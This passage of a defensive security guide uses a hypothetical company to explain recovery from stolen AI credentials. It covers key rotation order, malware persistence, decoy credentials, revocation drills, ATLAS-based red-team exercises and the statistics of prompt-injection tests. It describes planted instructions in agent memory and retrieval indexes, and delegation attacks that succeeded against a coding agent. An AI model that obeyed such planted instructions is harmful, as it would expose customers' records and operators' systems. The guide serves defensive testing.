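|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owners' and administrators' credentials | An intruder can use them to create new credentials and undo the rest of the work |
| 2 | Release token | An intruder can use it to send malware to every hotel |
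| 3 | Gateway's administrator key | An intruder can use it to read new provider keys as soon as Tarn installs them |
| 4 | Model providers' keys | An intruder who has copied them can bypass the gateway |
| 5 | Support agent's database credential | It exposes customer records but can't create other credentials |
| 6 | Keys that reach only test systems | They do the least harm |

If Tarn replaced the providers' keys before the gateway's administrator key, the thief could use the gateway to read the replacements. Docker recommends revoking all exposed credentials at the same time, before issuing new ones. People can't revoke them all in the same second, but they can list every exposed credential first and then work through the list without a break.

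This would cause a bigger outage than replacing one key at a time, because Tarn's builds and support agent would stop until the clean-up finished, but replacing keys gradually is riskier. According to GitHub, Aqua took a few days to replace its credentials in March, which gave the intruders time to steal the new ones.

Aqua also had trouble keeping the attackers out after the March releases. It contained the 19 March attack about three hours after it began, but Docker reports that early the next morning the attackers again pointed Trivy's "latest" tag at malicious content. Aqua Security says that on 22 March they published two more malicious images and made some of its internal repositories public. GitHub says the attackers published those images with separately stolen Docker Hub credentials, so locking down the GitHub accounts alone could not have prevented this.

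### Why new keys leak from an infected machine

Malware that steals credentials usually searches for them again each time it runs. Singh found that the malicious October release of LiteLLM ran whenever Python started. Suppose an engineer at Tarn has installed that release, then revokes the stolen gateway key and saves a new one on the same laptop. The next time any Python program starts, the malware can copy the new key and send it to the attacker.

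Tarn is then worse off than before in one respect, because its staff think they have dealt with the theft and have no plan to revoke the new key. Disconnecting the laptop stops the malware from sending the key, but reconnecting it before the rebuild would let the malware send it. The new key can also leak without malware if the thief still has a credential that can read the store where Tarn saves replacement keys.

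Deleting the malicious package may not remove everything it installed. Aqua Security found that the malicious Trivy program installed a second script on developers' machines, which would have stayed there after they deleted Trivy. The script started itself, waited five minutes and then regularly contacted a remote server for more code.

A container can also expose its host, the machine it runs on. Some people run Trivy with access to the Docker socket, the connection used to control the host's containers. Docker advises treating the entire host as compromised if a malicious Trivy image ran with that access.

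### Changes that survive new credentials

MITRE defines persistence as keeping access through restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions, and gives altered models and poisoned training data as examples. Defenders can detect changes to models, agent settings and tools by comparing them with recorded hashes and approved copies. eSecurity Planet recommends reviewing a compromised gateway and every MCP connection and downstream service it could reach.

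Agent memory is harder to check because it changes during normal work, so no approved copy matches it. The team can restore a backup from before the intrusion or review every entry added since then. Restoring is quicker, but the agent loses any legitimate entries saved after the backup. The team should also check scheduled tasks and the documents in the retrieval index, because instructions planted in either can reach the agent later.

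The backup has to predate the intruder's first possible access, which may be much earlier than the first visible damage. A 20 October backup of a system that the exposed LiteLLM key could reach would have come before the malicious release but ten days after the known break-in. The key had been public since May, so even a September backup would need to be checked for earlier misuse.

### Decoy credentials

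A decoy credential looks real, gives access to nothing and alerts its owner when someone tries to use it. The owner creates a separate cloud account for it, removes all of the credential's permissions and sets an alert for every attempted use. The alert needs to reach someone who can act on it, even at night.

Tarn could put a different decoy in each place an intruder might search:

- the engineer's laptop
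- the build job
- the gateway's settings
- the support agent's configuration
- a document in the retrieval index

Each decoy appears in only one place, so an alert shows Tarn where the thief has been. Tarn could also add an invented hotel to its customer database and raise an alert if the support agent opens that record. This could detect an intruder who uses the agent's real permissions without using a stolen key.

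Decoys produce few false alarms because no legitimate work needs them. The most likely causes of a false alarm are a secret scanner that tests the keys it finds and an employee who tries a key out of curiosity. The team should keep a private list of the decoys so it can identify scanner tests quickly.

An attacker may have broken in even if no decoy key has triggered an alert. The alert comes only when someone uses the key, which may be long after the theft, and a careful thief may recognise the decoy or choose another key. A team can test the alerts by using each decoy from an outside address and timing how long someone takes to respond.

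### Rehearsing revocation against a clock

A rehearsal measures how long access really lasts after an alert. The team creates a test credential, copies it to the places where a real one would be and reports it stolen without warning the people on duty. It then records when:

1. someone reads the alert
2. someone with authority decides to revoke the credential
3. someone revokes it
4. every copy and every session made with it stops working

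The last time, when the old credential stops working everywhere, matters most because a deleted key may still work for a while on some systems. The team measures it by trying the old credential repeatedly until every attempt fails.

Tarn can also use the separate times to decide what to improve. Suppose it takes 4 minutes to notice the alert, 25 to find someone with permission to revoke the key and 2 to revoke it. Faster revocation software could save at most 2 minutes, while giving a second person on duty the necessary permission could save most of the 25. Tarn can set a target for the total time using its calculation of losses from stolen keys.

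A team should hold some rehearsals at night, because having to wake staff delayed LiteLLM's clean-up in October. It should also revoke a few real credentials during planned maintenance, because revoking a test credential won't show which programs would stop working.

### Exercises built from ATLAS cases

An authorised exercise copies the steps of a known attack but replaces the harmful ones with harmless markers. The owner first agrees in writing which systems and accounts the testers may use, what data they may see, when they must stop and whom to call. If the exercise touches a supplier's system, the supplier must agree too. Cathedral and Anthropic's dispute over the rules of Cathedral's test shows why these terms need to be clear beforehand.

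ATLAS case AML.CS0028, in which Trend Micro's researchers altered a model in a mock container registry, could become this exercise:

1. Put a test image in the registry and record its hash.
2. Give the testers an account that should have permission only to read it.
3. Have them try to replace the image with a copy that contains a harmless marker file.
4. If the upload succeeds, see whether a test machine fetches and runs the marked copy.
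5. Record which steps the controls blocked, which steps appeared in the logs and how long staff took to respond.
6. Fix the weaknesses, restore the original image and repeat the exercise.

Some exercises should begin with the testers already inside the system. If every exercise starts from outside and the first control blocks the attack, the team learns nothing about the later controls. Tarn could give testers a copy of the engineer's laptop token and ask how far they can get in a day.

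MITRE is developing ready-made exercises through its Secure AI project, which aims to emulate adversaries using structured playbooks based on ATLAS (MITRE, *Secure AI v2*, 2025). The project has helped to create guidance, best practices and playbook structures for these exercises, according to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026).

The team wrote its first scenarios, including the chatbot attacks, as code for Ansible, a tool that sets up computers from written instructions. This lets users choose which model to test. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter wrote that the team planned to release the code publicly on the ATLAS GitHub site and to create plugins for Caldera, MITRE's software for running simulated attacks. At that point, the project had produced an initial codebase and material for planning exercises, but had not announced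 a finished public tool.

### How much 60 failed attacks prove

A language model may resist a planted message once and follow it the next time, so a single test says little. Suppose a team makes 60 independent attempts to steer an agent and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, the chance that all 60 fail is:

(1 − p)^60

To find the highest success rate that the result leaves reasonably possible, the team sets this chance to 5%:

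(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = about 4.9%

If all 60 attempts fail, the team can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is no higher than about 5%, because a higher rate would produce 60 straight failures less than 5% of the time. For any test without a success, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

A 5% success rate is still dangerous when an attacker can try repeatedly. The chance that ten independent attempts succeed at least once is:

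1 − 0.95^10 = about 40%

The table gives the same calculation for larger and smaller tests, using rounded success rates.

| Failed attempts, with no success | Highest rate left at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in 10 attacks at that rate | Chance in 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 60 | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

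These are the worst rates consistent with each test, so the true rates may be much lower. But an agent that reads email from strangers could receive 100 malicious messages in a day, so 60 successful defences wouldn't be enough to trust it with every customer's record.

The attempts also have to be independent. If the team sends six messages ten times each, the results may depend mostly on the wording. In the extreme case, where each wording either always works or never works, the 60 attempts count as only six. The highest success rate the team couldn't rule out would then be 39% instead of 5%.

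The bound is even less reliable against adaptive attackers, who learn from each failure. It applies only if future attacks resemble the tested ones, but an attacker can keep changing the message or switch to a different method. In the coding-agent experiments by He and colleagues, Claude Code resisted all the older attack methods. After 130 failures with one of those methods, a tester would estimate a success rate below about 2.3%, yet attacks through delegation succeeded in 31.7% of attempts.

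A team should therefore give skilled testers time to revise their attacks, and report the number of attempts and methods with the result. Repeating the same messages would make the estimate for those messages more precise but would not protect against new ones.

Sending the same request 60 times adds little when a permission check is fixed, such as a database rule that always rejects requests for another customer's record. The team learns more by trying each type of record, user and request once, including unusual values, because a programming error may affect only one of them.

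### Uses and limits of technique coverage

A single ATT&CK or ATLAS technique can cover many different weaknesses. Valid Accounts, for example, applies to every password, key, token and cookie an organisation has. Many security teams colour in a chart of these techniques as they add controls, but a fully coloured chart doesn't show that a system is secure. A team might test multi-factor login on one account, mark Valid Accounts as covered and leave an old administrator key working.

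A tick can also stand for different levels of protection. One team may tick a technique because it owns a relevant product, while another may do so because it has blocked the attack in an exercise. A rule that detects only the domain used in the March attack on LiteLLM would earn a tick, but it would stop working once the attackers registered another domain. A rule that detects a program collecting many kinds of credentials would be harder to avoid. MITRE's Summiting the Pyramid project helps defenders measure the depth and quality of their detection, which a coloured chart doesn't show.

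Covering each technique separately can also miss how an attacker combines them. At LiteLLM in October, an attacker with one stolen token could switch off the restrictions protecting releases, so the number of controls mattered less than the route an attacker could take past them.

The ATLAS list of techniques keeps changing. Cunningham and Dotter report that this phase of the Secure AI project helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS moved to monthly releases. A company that covered all 66 techniques in September 2025 and kept the same defences would have covered at most about 65% of the 101 listed the following July. ATLAS also has no matching technique for some attacks on AI systems that appear in ATT&CK, such as taking a cloud role with more privileges.

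Coverage is still useful for finding attacks that a team hasn't considered and for choosing what to test next. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends the catalogue as a shared vocabulary for threat modelling, because teams without one often overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. Another list can help reveal gaps, and NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, focused on agents, on 9 November. It is accepting comments until 18 December.

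A more useful chart links each technique to a path on the organisation's own map. For agent tool invocation, Tarn's entry could list the path from email to the customer database, the limit of one customer record, the date of the last test and the number of attempts. Tarn should mark the entry as untested whenever it changes the agent's model, tools or permissions.
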